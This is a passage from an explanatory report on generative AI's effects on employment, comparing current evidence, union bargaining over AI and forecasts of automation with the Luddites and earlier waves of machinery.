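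Researchers also disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and falling junior employment. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that the link became much weaker once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to payroll data and still found the link. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work. The effects of AI and remote work will be hard to separate, because AI is most useful in jobs done at a computer, which are also the jobs people can do from home.

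### Job flows and new firms

All these studies test for job losses. Esposito and Zhang also looked for new work, which often appears in firms that did not exist before and may not appear in the statistics until years later. Both work for micro1, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but their figures on jobs come from public data.

In the computer era, between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms together lost almost a million a year. By 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later provided 42% of jobs on company payrolls. Five years after opening, each year's group of new firms still had about 80% of its original jobs.

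These totals cannot show the effect of computers. New firms always add jobs, whatever the technology, since a firm cannot lose jobs in the year it opens. Comparing industries is more useful. By 1982, established firms had lost more employment in industries where inventions had automated more of the work. New firms in those industries seemed to make up part of the loss by 1998, but the margin of error was larger than the estimated gain. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that computers first reduced employment at established firms, but only weak evidence that new firms later replaced those jobs.

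Esposito and Zhang then compared 72 industries from late 2022 to the first quarter of 2026, using government records of jobs gained and lost as workplaces open, grow, shrink and close. Workplaces that were already open when ChatGPT appeared lost jobs equal to 13.6% of their industries' 2019 employment. They were losing jobs no faster than in the three years before, and new workplaces more than replaced the loss. Industries more exposed to AI did not do significantly worse. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with an extra loss of 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9 points. New workplaces did not create more jobs in the more exposed industries either.

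The lack of a measurable link between AI and jobs could mean that AI has had no effect on employment, or that the effect has been too slow to see. Esposito and Zhang built a model to estimate what a slow effect would look like. In their model, AI makes computing 50% more efficient, so firms automate more tasks. Established firms save labour at once but need time to find more customers, and new products take time to develop. If the whole improvement arrived at once, paid hours would fall 4.6% immediately, and real wages would also fall. If it spread over about seven years, which is closer to how employers have adopted AI, hours would dip by only 0.23% after about four years and recover three years later.

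A dip of 0.23% is too small to detect in these job records. The result rules out a sudden shock of the size in the model, but a gradual effect would look the same as no effect. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge this, and their paper does not prove that AI is harmless.

The eventual recovery also depends on the model's assumptions. In one version, where people take more of their higher income as leisure, hours are still about 0.5% below their starting level after fifteen years. In all versions, the improvement in AI stops at 50%. If AI keeps improving at the rate Mertens and colleagues measured, with failures halving every two or three years, established firms might still be shedding work when the model has them hiring again.

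Esposito and Zhang expect a slow effect to appear first within occupations and in the hiring of newcomers, and only later in whole industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found their gap in those first two places. That makes a delayed effect somewhat more likely than no effect, but other causes, such as remote work, would also affect those places first.

Early evidence also points to more new firms. Marchesi and Tang estimated that after ChatGPT's release the number of new firms rose more than 10% faster in industries where AI can help with the tasks of starting a business. Bena, Bian and Giannetti found about 20% more start-ups in industries exposed to AI. They also found faster growth in employment and wages there, which is hard to reconcile with the flat payroll figures. The new firms tend to be smaller than earlier ones, and many have no employees besides the founder. In job records up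 to early 2026, they had not yet hired enough people to make employment in exposed industries stand out.

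## How workers have resisted AI, compared with earlier resistance

Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners for jobs exposed to AI, and people who were never hired cannot strike. Organised resistance has come instead from established workers in strong unions, most of whom have not lost work to AI. They have used contract negotiations to set terms for its use while employers still need them.

### Hollywood, 2023 and 2026

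The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, went on strike in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. Writers were angry mainly about their pay from streaming services, but they also wanted rules on AI. The strike lasted 148 days. According to Louisville Public Media's *Writers union votes to ratify contract ending one of Hollywood's longest strikes* (2023), 99% of votes were in favour of the contract that ended the dispute.

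The AI rules are mostly about money and credit. *Artificial Intelligence*, the WGA's guide for members, explains that nothing an AI produces counts as literary material. Without that rule, a studio could generate a screenplay, hire a writer to fix it and pay only the smaller fee for a rewrite. Under the contract, the studio must treat that person as the script's first writer. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require them to. The AI rules do not set how many writers a studio must employ.

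Writers agreed their next contract in April 2026 without a strike. Screen Daily reports that 90% of the 4,738 members who voted approved it, and that about 9,000 had voted in 2023. The guild had concentrated on its health fund, because there were fewer jobs in the industry and medical costs had soared. The one addition on AI listed in the WGA's summary of the deal requires a studio to notify the guild if it licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can then ask to discuss payment. Writers did not win a right to refuse or a fixed share of the money, though the guild reserves the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law.

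Actors struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over digital replicas, which are AI copies of a real performer's face or voice. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules requiring informed consent and pay for replicas of its members, living or dead. By 2026 actors' worry had shifted to synthetic performers, invented characters that copy no particular person, such as the AI-generated "actress" Tilly Norwood.

TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* describes a rule that actors won in the contract. A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must bargain with the union and show that the performer would add "significant additional value" compared with both a live actor and a paid replica of one. If they cannot agree, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages higher than an actor's pay, which could cancel the saving from not hiring an actor. The two sides did not define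 "significant additional value", so the rule could prove strict or nearly worthless, depending on the first arbitrations.

### Docks, car plants and newsrooms

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, made one of the boldest demands of the period when it declared that it would accept neither automated nor semi-automated equipment. The dispute was about cranes and had little to do with generative AI. About 45,000 dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024. They went back after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, on condition that the two sides reached a settlement on automation by 15 January, according to Fortune (2025).

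The union's announcement, *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (ILA, 2025), promised "full protections against automation". Wiseman (2025) described more of a compromise in *U.S. dockworkers approve a 6-year contract that will avoid a strike*. Ports gained more freedom to bring in new equipment, but they have to hire new workers when they do, and they cannot automate fully. The hiring rule goes further than the 1960 agreement on the Pacific coast, which protected only existing members, because it will also benefit would-be dockworkers if ports follow it.

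In January 2026, Hyundai's union in South Korea said that "not a single robot" could enter a workplace without its agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026). The carmaker owns Boston Dynamics, which makes a humanoid robot called Atlas, and plans to use the robot at its plant in the American state of Georgia by 2028. Union members voted in June to authorise a strike. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, puts the vote at 92%, and The Korea Times (2026) at more than 86% of about 40,000 members. The higher figure probably leaves out members who did not vote.

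Strikes at Hyundai began on 13 July, and on 21 August the union held its first full-day walkout in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts the lost production at about 55,200 vehicles. In the settlement, Hyundai agreed to share information about new technology, respond to changes jointly with the union, and add 500 technical workers over two years. The union did not win a veto. Hyundai said both sides accepted that robots were essential to the company's survival.

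Only 61.5% of voters backed the Hyundai deal, a far smaller share than in the American disputes. The first robots are due at a plant whose workers the Korean union does not represent, so the hardest argument is probably still to come.

Journalists have treated AI as one grievance among several. A photograph in Smith (2026), *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, shows members of the New York Times Guild rallying in May 2026 for AI protections, affordable health care, hybrid work and higher pay. In November, Reuters journalists authorised what would have been their first open-ended strike since 1980, according to Culpepper (2026), *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages*. Lindsay (2026), *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*, reported a provisional deal on 7 December that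 averted the strike and included limits on AI.

All these agreements are recent, and a contract clause is not evidence that it saved anyone's job. They also cover only a small part of the workforce. Most clerks, programmers and customer-service staff have no union to negotiate for them.

### Resistance outside bargaining

The scale of refusal at work is hard to judge because an employee who quietly ignores an AI tool leaves no record. Screenwriters have a contractual right to refuse to use AI tools, and the WGA also tells them to say no if a studio wants AI to transcribe a pitch meeting. The guild gives this advice because it regards a transcript as unpaid written work, not because AI might replace writers.

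Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on 21 March 2026 to demand a pause in AI development. Groups that campaign for a pause, such as PauseAI, mostly warn that people could lose control of advanced AI, though a pause might also protect jobs. Job fears were more obvious at graduation ceremonies where students booed speakers who praised AI. NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) links the booing to students' anxiety about finding work.

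Of all the resistance to AI, attacks on driverless cars look most like machine-breaking, but there is little sign that drivers' jobs were the reason. In February 2024 a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed and burned a car belonging to Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. In June 2025 people burned several more in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Drivers themselves turned to politics through their union, the Teamsters, which persuaded California's legislature to pass a bill requiring a human operator in heavy self-driving lorries. The governor vetoed it in 2023 and a similar bill in 2024.

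Campaigns against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, have come closer to stopping what they oppose. In June 2026 New York moved towards a law that would pause their construction. That month hundreds of people attended a planning meeting about a data centre proposed for Tonawanda, in the west of the state. Northeastern University's *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intellgience?* reports that speakers talked about pollution, because the site had belonged to a coke plant that contaminated the area. Conniff (2026), in *The Return of the Luddites*, describes both this kind of opposition and students' rejection of AI in classrooms as responses to corporate power over daily life. Few of the data centre campaigners seem to have been defending their own jobs.

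### Who claims the Luddite name

Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the Luddites and calls himself one, told NPR that the original Luddites opposed technology "being used to exploit people". He wants people to ask how a machine will affect work and society before they accept it. By contrast, members of student "Luddite clubs" give up smartphones, mostly because they worry about social media and mental health. In New York, anonymous activists organised a "Summer of Ludd" in 2026, with events free of social media.

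Others still use "Luddite" as an insult. David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, called the belief that AI will destroy jobs a Luddite idea. The insult can be applied very loosely. Fortune (2023) recalls that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates were jointly nominated for a "Luddite Award" in 2015 for warning about the dangers of AI.

*The Ghost of Ned Ludd Would Like a Word* (Thomas, 2026), a satirical interview, defends the Luddites much as Merchant does. Its Ned Ludd points out that textile workers had asked for a minimum wage, gradual introduction of machinery, and a tax on machine-finished cloth to support the unemployed. This is a useful correction to the use of "Luddite" as an insult, but it makes the movement sound more uniform than it was. It fits Nottinghamshire's knitters better than Yorkshire's croppers, who wanted the shearing frame gone regardless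 of who owned it.

Some programmers who fear AI have also adopted the Luddites' cause. In *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI* (2026), the software engineer Goedecke argues that they are more like the mechanics who built the looms, because commercial software makes money by taking over tasks that somebody would otherwise be paid to do. His examples include typing pools, travel agencies and typesetting firms. He adds that machines later took over the mechanics' own work, and that the mechanics' 1852 dispute collapsed partly because the public saw them as hypocrites.

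The comparison fits the occupations well, since software developers, like the Victorian engineers, prospered by making machines that changed other trades. It explains the events of 1852 less well, since the men went back to work because their funds had run low, and they had never asked employers to remove the machine tools. The moral argument is strongest against people with long careers in software. Payroll evidence suggests that those who have lost out so far are mostly young people trying to enter the occupation, who have done little to automate other people's work. Goedecke himself excuses people who have not profited from automation.

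### Rights, other work and results

| Workers | Legal position | Other work | Main demand | State's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancashire spinners, 1779–80 | Could petition, but had no vote | Plenty in weaving | Limits on Arkwright's machines | Troops; Parliament sided with manufacturers | A brief halt |
| Yorkshire croppers, 1812 | Unions illegal | Little in a slump | Removal of shearing frames | Troops and hangings | Large mills kept the machines |
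| Farm labourers, 1830 | Unions legal but weak | Little in winter | Removal of threshers, higher wages | Troops, transportation, some hangings | Machines came back slowly |
| American printers, 1889 | Strong legal union | Trade growing | Control of the Linotype | Little part | Members ran the machines |
| Pacific dockworkers, 1960 | Strong legal union | Trade growing | A share of the savings | Fear of an imposed settlement | Pay guarantees, fewer new jobs |
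| London printers, 1986 | Legal union, but no sympathy strikes | Shrinking | Jobs at the new plant | Police and courts helped the employer | Payments but no jobs |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Strong legal union | Shrinking | Rules on use | Little part | Rules on pay, credit and consent |
| East Coast dockworkers, 2024 | Strong legal union | Few jobs as well paid | A ban | President-elect backed them | Limits and a hiring rule |
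| Hyundai workers, 2026 | Could strike once mediation ended | Own jobs not yet affected | A veto | Mediation | Consultation and 500 posts |

Workers have rarely won a ban on new machinery. The threshing machine came closest to being an exception, and many farmers found it barely worth having. East Coast dockworkers did unusually well with a similar demand. President-elect Donald Trump publicly backed them after meeting their leaders in December 2024, which their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, called a major boost. Even so, the union had to give employers more room to use new equipment than it had wanted.

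Workers have more often won rules on who runs a machine, or a share of the savings, when the employer could not produce much without them, as with the American printers and the Pacific dockworkers. Legal rights alone were not enough for London's compositors in 1986, when journalists could set the type themselves. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked, the screenwriters would be in a similar position to the compositors, although their rules on credit and pay would still make it expensive for a studio to use AI drafts with a human writer.

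The availability of other jobs has affected both what workers demand and how angry they are. Resistance was weaker where there were other jobs, as in Lancashire after 1779 and near factory towns in 1830. But good prospects can also encourage strikes for higher pay, as they did in newly electrified Swedish parishes. The AI disputes fall somewhere between these cases. Writers, dockworkers and car workers mostly still have jobs, so they can stop production, but many of them could not easily find equally good ones.

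### No fixed order

Popular accounts tend to present the Luddites' resistance as a progression from petitions to violence to bargaining. NPR describes peaceful appeals in newspapers, followed by threats and machine-breaking, and Thomas credits the movement with preparing the way for legal unions. Workers may not always follow this order, but the croppers fit the first two steps, since they attacked shearing frames only after Parliament had repealed the laws that protected them.

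Many other groups do not fit this sequence. Lancashire's spinners burned Arkwright's mill in October 1779 and petitioned Parliament the following April. Nottinghamshire's knitters negotiated and broke frames in the same winter, then asked for a law. American printers claimed Linotype work for their members without a riot, and Hollywood's writers started with a strike. The sequence can also run backwards, as at Wapping in 1986, when unions that had bargained with newspaper owners for generations ended up in violent confrontations with the police.

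The legalisation of unions explains much of the long decline in machine-breaking, but did not end it at once. The Swing riots came six years after Parliament lifted its ban on unions. Farm labourers still had little practical chance to organise, and in 1834 a court sentenced six of them from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation for swearing an oath when they formed a union. Workers seem to choose whatever method is open to them and likely to hurt the employer, so the order in which they use these methods varies from case to case.

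Within the same few years, different people with different complaints have responded to AI with strikes, appeals to legislatures and some vandalism. Destroying the machines has become much harder. A knitter in 1811 could find the frame used to undercut him in a cottage a few miles away. Breaking a clerk's computer today would not stop the model that drafts her letters, which may run in a guarded data centre in another state.

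## The speed and scope of AI compared with earlier waves

Electric motors were good machines by 1900, but American factories took another quarter of a century to rebuild around them. Machines improve, people adopt them and jobs change at different speeds, and claims that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology often confuse these speeds. The measures differ between waves, so the table allows only rough comparisons.

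| Wave | Improvement of the machine | Adoption | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | Labour for 100 pounds of cotton yarn fell from 2,000 hours to 300, 1780–1795 | Most fibres within about 30 years | Women short of work from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s |
| Power loom | From about 36 passes a minute to 76, 1811–1822 | From 2,400 looms to about 100,000 in 20 years | 200,000 fewer hand weavers, 1834–1850 |
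| Electric motor | – | From under 5% of factory power to 78%, 1900–1929 | Factory jobs level in the 1920s while output rose by half |
| Computer | Price fell about 14% a year, 1984–2015 | From 25% of workers to 56%, 1984–2003 | Middle-paid jobs fell from 60% of employment to 46%, 1979–2012 |
| Generative AI | Failures on text tasks halved every two or three years | From 33% of workers to 45%, 2024–2026 | Little overall, but fewer openings for young workers |

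AI is improving quickly by historical standards, though early spinning machinery also improved fast. If hand spinning still took 50,000 hours for 100 pounds of yarn when Hargreaves built his jenny, the labour needed halved about every four years from 1764 to 1795. AI's price has fallen much faster. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as the first ChatGPT fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. At a 14% annual decline, computer prices would have taken more than 35 years to fall that far.

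### How fast workers and firms adopt it

The share of employed American adults who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in the summer of 2024 to 45% in the spring of 2026, according to surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results in its FRED data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

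Esposito and Zhang compare these figures with government surveys of earlier technologies. They count years from the first usable product, which they date to 1977 for the personal computer, 1995 for the internet and 2019 for generative AI, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model. The comparison changes if the count starts from the IBM PC of 1981 and ChatGPT instead.

| Share of workers using it | Years since first usable product | Years since IBM PC or ChatGPT |
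|---|---|---|
| Computer, 25% in 1984 | 7 | 3 |
| Computer, 46% in 1993 | 16 | 12 |
| Internet, 16% in 1997 | 2 | – |
| Internet, 42% in 2001 | 6 | – |
| Generative AI, 33% in 2024 | 5 | Under 2 |
| Generative AI, 45% in 2026 | 7 | 3½ |

Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI has spread fast, but that the internet reached a similar share of workers about as long after its introduction. Their conclusion depends on dating AI from GPT-2, which few people outside AI research ever used. Counted from ChatGPT, AI has spread faster than computers or the internet did. AI was also easier to adopt. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that computers and internet connections cost more and needed more equipment. By 2022 most office workers already had both, and they could try a chatbot in a web browser.

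Adoption also depends on employers. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found large differences in AI use between the United States and Europe in *Mind the Gap*. Differences in the mix of workers and firms explained part of the gap, but AI use was also closely linked to how firms manage staff and whether they encourage staff to try AI.

A smaller share of firms than of workers uses AI. The Census Bureau found 3.7% of American employers using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 10% in October 2025. The next month it began asking about AI in any part of the business, and the share rose to 17%, so much of that rise came from the new question. By October 2026 it was 24%. The survey counts a small shop the same as a large bank, which is one reason its figure is so much lower than the share of workers. Some workers also use AI that their employers have not introduced. *Organizational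 AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reported a Gallup survey in which 52% of employees used AI at work but only 47% said their organisation had integrated it, and a fifth did not know whether it had.

### How much work AI does

None of these figures measures how much work AI has taken over. The number of power looms was a rough measure of how much weaving was done by machine, but someone who asks a chatbot to tidy an email twice a year counts as an AI user. Gallup found in August 2026 that 53% of American employees used AI at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. The trend is also disputed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that one recent survey recorded a fall in use at work while the others recorded rises.

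To look more closely at the work itself, Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the team's own summary, describes AI use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by a majority of the people who did them. The highest share was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

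In the survey, "help" could mean anything from checking a paragraph to writing the whole document, so even the task figures are an upper limit on replacement. The output of spinning mills was not ambiguous in this way, because women at wheels had spun none of the machine-made yarn.

### How fast jobs have changed since 1880

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, measured the pace of change in American jobs with an index they call churn. They sorted workers into about 20 groups of occupations and added up the changes in each group's share of employment over a decade, counting rises and falls alike. Sales jobs fell from 10.8% of employment in 2012 to 9.1% in 2022, which adds 1.7 points. Business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4. The Yale Budget Lab adds up changes in the same way for its index but halves the total.

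The most disruptive period was 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of jobs fell by more than 13 percentage points, transport's fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways, and office work grew rapidly. The years from 1880 to 1900, which are counted together because there is no usable census data for 1890, also saw more change than any decade of the computer era. The calmest period was 1990 to 2017, which included most of the spread of the internet and the alarm over the 47% estimate. *False Alarmism* (2017), from the technology policy institute ITIF, also found occupational change at a historic low, using a separate count that began in 1850.

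The index misses moves between jobs in the same broad group. Telephone operators and typists both belong to the office group, so if every operator had become a typist, the switch would have added nothing to churn. The index also misses changes within an occupation. According to Equitable Growth's *New data on the changing U.S. occupational structure*, the economist Enghin Atalay and three colleagues found that most shifts in tasks since the 1960s happened within occupations. If AI mainly changes the tasks lawyers and analysts do, churn will barely rise.

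Deming and colleagues also saw signs that change was speeding up again. Between 2016 and 2022, high-paid occupations' share of employment rose by about four percentage points, while the shares of low-paid and middle-paid occupations each fell by about two. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% of employment in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023, as shoppers moved online. When the economists extended their index to 2022, the years after the pandemic looked far less stable than the 2010s. Marginal Revolution's *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), a blog post on the study, called the previous four years more disruptive than any since the 1970s, but said it was too early to separate the effects of AI from those of Covid. Most of that change came before ChatGPT's release. The Yale index, which covers the years since, shows only slightly more change than in the internet's early years.

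### How many workers AI could affect

Each earlier wave affected a limited, though sometimes large, part of the workforce. Spinners made up about 8% of the British population in 1770, perhaps a sixth of all workers. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900. Telephone operating employed a tiny share of all workers but was a common first job for young women.

The best-known estimate for language models, from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, is that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as affected if a language model, in some cases with extra software, could at least halve the time needed to do it. A person might still do an affected task, because the test was of speed.

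The 19% is the better figure to compare with the spinners and farm workers, because a worker who loses a tenth of her tasks usually keeps her job. By that measure, AI's reach is about as wide as that of the spinning machines and less than half as wide as that of farm machinery. But the figures for spinners and farm workers count people in occupations that later shrank, while the 19% is an estimate of what early models could do in principle. Models have improved a good deal since 2023, which would raise the estimate, but actual use often falls short of what models can do. For example, exposure scores predict that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but 17% do, probably because they handle private records. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers, by contrast, use it about twice as much as predicted.

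Wool spinners, croppers and farmhands who lost their jobs to machines could hope for work in another trade that machines had not entered. Generative AI reached law, accounting, programming, translation and advertising within a few months, so a displaced office worker who looks for another office job will find AI there too.

### What two centuries of patents show

Schmidt and colleagues provide the longest comparison of technologies and jobs. They matched patents to about 84,000 task descriptions and counted a task as exposed to a patent if the two texts were more similar than 95% of pairs from the same period.

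Occupations with average exposure one standard deviation higher grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade. If their exposure was also one standard deviation more concentrated, the shortfall was six or seven points smaller. The effects grew for about fifty years and then levelled off.

Concentrated exposure does less harm because workers can shift to the tasks that machines don't do. Suppose two occupations each have ten tasks that take equal time, and machines could save a tenth of the work in each occupation, so average exposure is the same. In the first, a machine takes over one task completely. The worker spends the freed hours on the other nine, which her employer now wants more of because the whole job has become cheaper. In the second, a machine does a tenth of every task, so every task the worker could turn to has a cheap mechanical substitute.

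This evidence is weaker than the finding on average exposure. The two measures are correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the effect of concentration shrinks sharply when the economists account for how much of each occupation was initially manual or mental. In a comment published with the study, the economist William Kerr argued that the protection might not last, because a company that has automated every task but one in a warehouse has a strong incentive to automate the last. Without people, it can change the warehouse's whole layout and even its location.

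Schmidt and colleagues also checked whether inventors had aimed their machines at occupations that were already shrinking. They predicted each decade's inventions from earlier breakthroughs in unrelated fields, such as advances in information storage that led to better calculating machines, and the results hardly changed. The link between exposure and jobs was weak from 1880 to 1920, perhaps because the census kept changing its occupational categories, so they concentrated on the years after 1910.

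### From manual to mental tasks

For most of the period, new technology mainly took over manual work, and occupations whose manual tasks were more exposed lost ground both before and after 1960. Occupations whose mental tasks were more exposed, by contrast, grew faster between 1910 and 1970, as accountants did with calculating machines. From the 1960s they grew more slowly, because software could do some of the thinking. Since the mid-1980s, a rising share of inventions has matched mental tasks. Exposure of tasks that involve dealing with people had no clear effect in either period.

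Machines mostly replaced manual work, so technology favoured educated workers. It raised demand for the occupations with the most educated workers by about 1.1 percentage points a year relative to those with the least educated. This accounts for roughly a third of the difference in growth between the two groups. Schmidt and colleagues expect AI to reverse this pattern.

The forecast rests on a model of the next ten years. The model is built on the assumption that AI can do every mental task that takes less than a year to learn, and is half as effective at tasks that take one to five years. About a third of all tasks are then exposed. Another assumption is that AI gets cheaper by 14% a year, as computers did.

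| Groups compared | Effect of technology, 1910–2020, per year | Forecast effect of AI, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Most educated fifth of occupations against the least educated | +1.1 | –0.65 |
| Occupations with the most women against those with the fewest | +0.8 | –0.53 |
| Managers, professionals and technicians against factory, transport and building workers | +0.9 | –0.29 to –0.85 |

A loss of 0.65% a year adds up to about 6% over the decade, much slower than the decline of farm work. With Eloundou and colleagues' measure of exposure, the annual loss nearly doubles to 1.21%.

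The forecast covers only relative demand, not whether the total number of jobs will rise or fall. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) explains that blue-collar work might become a larger share of a smaller total. The model leaves out new tasks, which could favour either group. It also assumes a fall in prices that looks much too slow for AI, so the shift could be larger than predicted. Kerr's main objection is that companies are connecting AI to robots and vehicles, which would expose manual work to automation again. He also recalled that few people in 2009 would have named ride-hailing as the smartphone's largest effect on work.

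The evidence so far is mixed. High-paid jobs were still growing as a share of employment when Deming and colleagues' figures ended, but those figures cover little of the generative AI period. White-collar employment has fallen since then, as the forecast would suggest, although AI may explain only part of the fall.

### Why history might repeat itself

In *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, a post in the newsletter Forked Lightning, Deming argues that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies. He cites a study of 166 countries by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, which found that countries adopted new technologies on average about 45 years after their invention. He reasons that if the breakthroughs behind generative AI date from 2014 to 2017, its spread could take another four decades. He also argues that people's wants grow with their incomes. American spending on health,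 for example, rose from 5% of national income in 1960 to more than 17% even as medicine became far more effective, and health care employs more people than ever.

His timing estimate has already proved wrong in one respect, since 45% of workers were using AI within a decade of 2017. He could fairly reply that electric lighting also reached many buildings before factories learned to use motors well, and that the shallow use Bick and colleagues found is typical of an early stage. Their survey also suggests that use will deepen, because people who had used AI for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks.

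The argument from new tasks has a good but uneven record. Esposito and Zhang, using data from David Autor and three co-authors, report that job titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% of American labour in 2000, while titles added between 2000 and 2018, almost twice as long a period, accounted for only 9.9% in 2018. The economist Jeffrey Lin, using a different list of titles, put new work at 4.4% in 2000, so its exact share is uncertain. New work continued to appear in both counts, but at least in the first it was slowing before generative AI existed.

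Some new work has emerged alongside AI. Revelio Labs found that employment in AI-related roles grew 19% between November 2022 and August 2026, compared with 3% for other roles. The AI-related roles are a small part of the workforce, and many consist of building AI or checking its results, which better AI might also do.

### Horses, and machines that do the new tasks

The economist Wassily Leontief raised that possibility in 1983, when he compared workers with horses. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules during the First World War and only about 3 million by 1960. For most of the nineteenth century, new machines had increased the demand for horses. Railways needed them to haul goods to and from stations, and the number of working horses in Britain did not peak until 1901, at more than 3 million. Then lorries and tractors took over the remaining tasks. The economic historian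 Gregory Clark pointed out that there was always a wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but that wage no longer covered the cost of their feed.

Two centuries of rising employment do not guarantee that it will keep rising. The long boom in the use of horses lasted only as long as there was work that machines could not do. Unlike horses, people can learn new tasks, own shares in the machines and vote, and many customers prefer to deal with a person. But learning new tasks stops being an advantage if machines learn them just as fast and more cheaply.

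In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) model how wages change as machines gradually take over more complex tasks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. If there is no limit to how complex people's tasks can become, and automation is slow enough, there is always work for people and wages can rise for ever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if machines take over tasks faster than the economy builds the equipment to employ everybody in the remaining ones.

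Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. AI eventually does all the work that would otherwise hold back growth, and people may keep some of the rest. A worker's wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. If that computing power could earn $30 an hour elsewhere, employers will pay a person up to $30. Wages need not collapse, but labour's share of income falls towards zero. For example, if workers start with 60% of income and their pay stays level while output rises tenfold, their share falls to 6%.

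Less automation produces a milder version of the same result. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union after AI has taken over another 5% of tasks in private firms and 2.5% in public services, cutting the cost of each task by a fifth. Output grows 12%, but private firms' total costs fall by only about 1%, which raises wages by about 2%. Most of the extra output goes to owners of capital. These results assume that firms can get as much capital as they want. If the amount of capital is fixed, wages fall.

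The models of full automation apply only if no kind of work stays out of reach. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved on long tasks as well as short ones, which gives little reason to expect that complex office work will stay out of reach. Physical work is a better candidate for now. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, nobody reported using AI to drive trucks, take samples from patients or assist with medical procedures. But the survey asked about generative AI, and self-driving vehicles already carry paying passengers in several cities, so this is weaker evidence than it appears that physical work is safe from automation.

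### What rapid job loss would require

Some forecasters expect AI to match the best human experts very soon. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI overtaking the best AI researchers during 2027. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise American unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Unemployment was still 4.0% in November 2026. A rise to 10% by 2030 would put about ten million more people out of work.

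An AI that beats top researchers would not displace workers unless it were also cheaper. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm hands a task to AI only if the computing and the human review together cost less than the worker. Suppose a clerk paid $30 an hour takes an hour to write a report. If the AI costs $1 but somebody on the same pay must spend 40 minutes reviewing the result, the firm pays $21. If review takes five minutes, it pays $3.50. Expert-level AI could therefore cause a sudden change in offices where AI has seemed disappointing, because fewer errors mean less checking. Fewer errors would not help in jobs where the law or the customer insists on a responsible person.

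If millions of firms tried to replace staff with AI in the same year, they would bid up the price of computing power, and some workers would remain cheaper than machines until companies had built more data centres. Even then, jobs would fall only if customers bought little more of the product as it became cheaper, as happened with food but not with cotton cloth in the 1780s.

Speed matters most in Esposito and Zhang's simulations. The same gain in AI's efficiency cut paid hours by 4.6% when it arrived all at once, by between 1.1% and 1.9% in most cases when it took two years to spread, and by less than 1% when it took five years or longer. An AI agent that can read a firm's documents and use its existing software needs much less preparation than the electric motor did, and a more capable one might do most of the reorganising itself.
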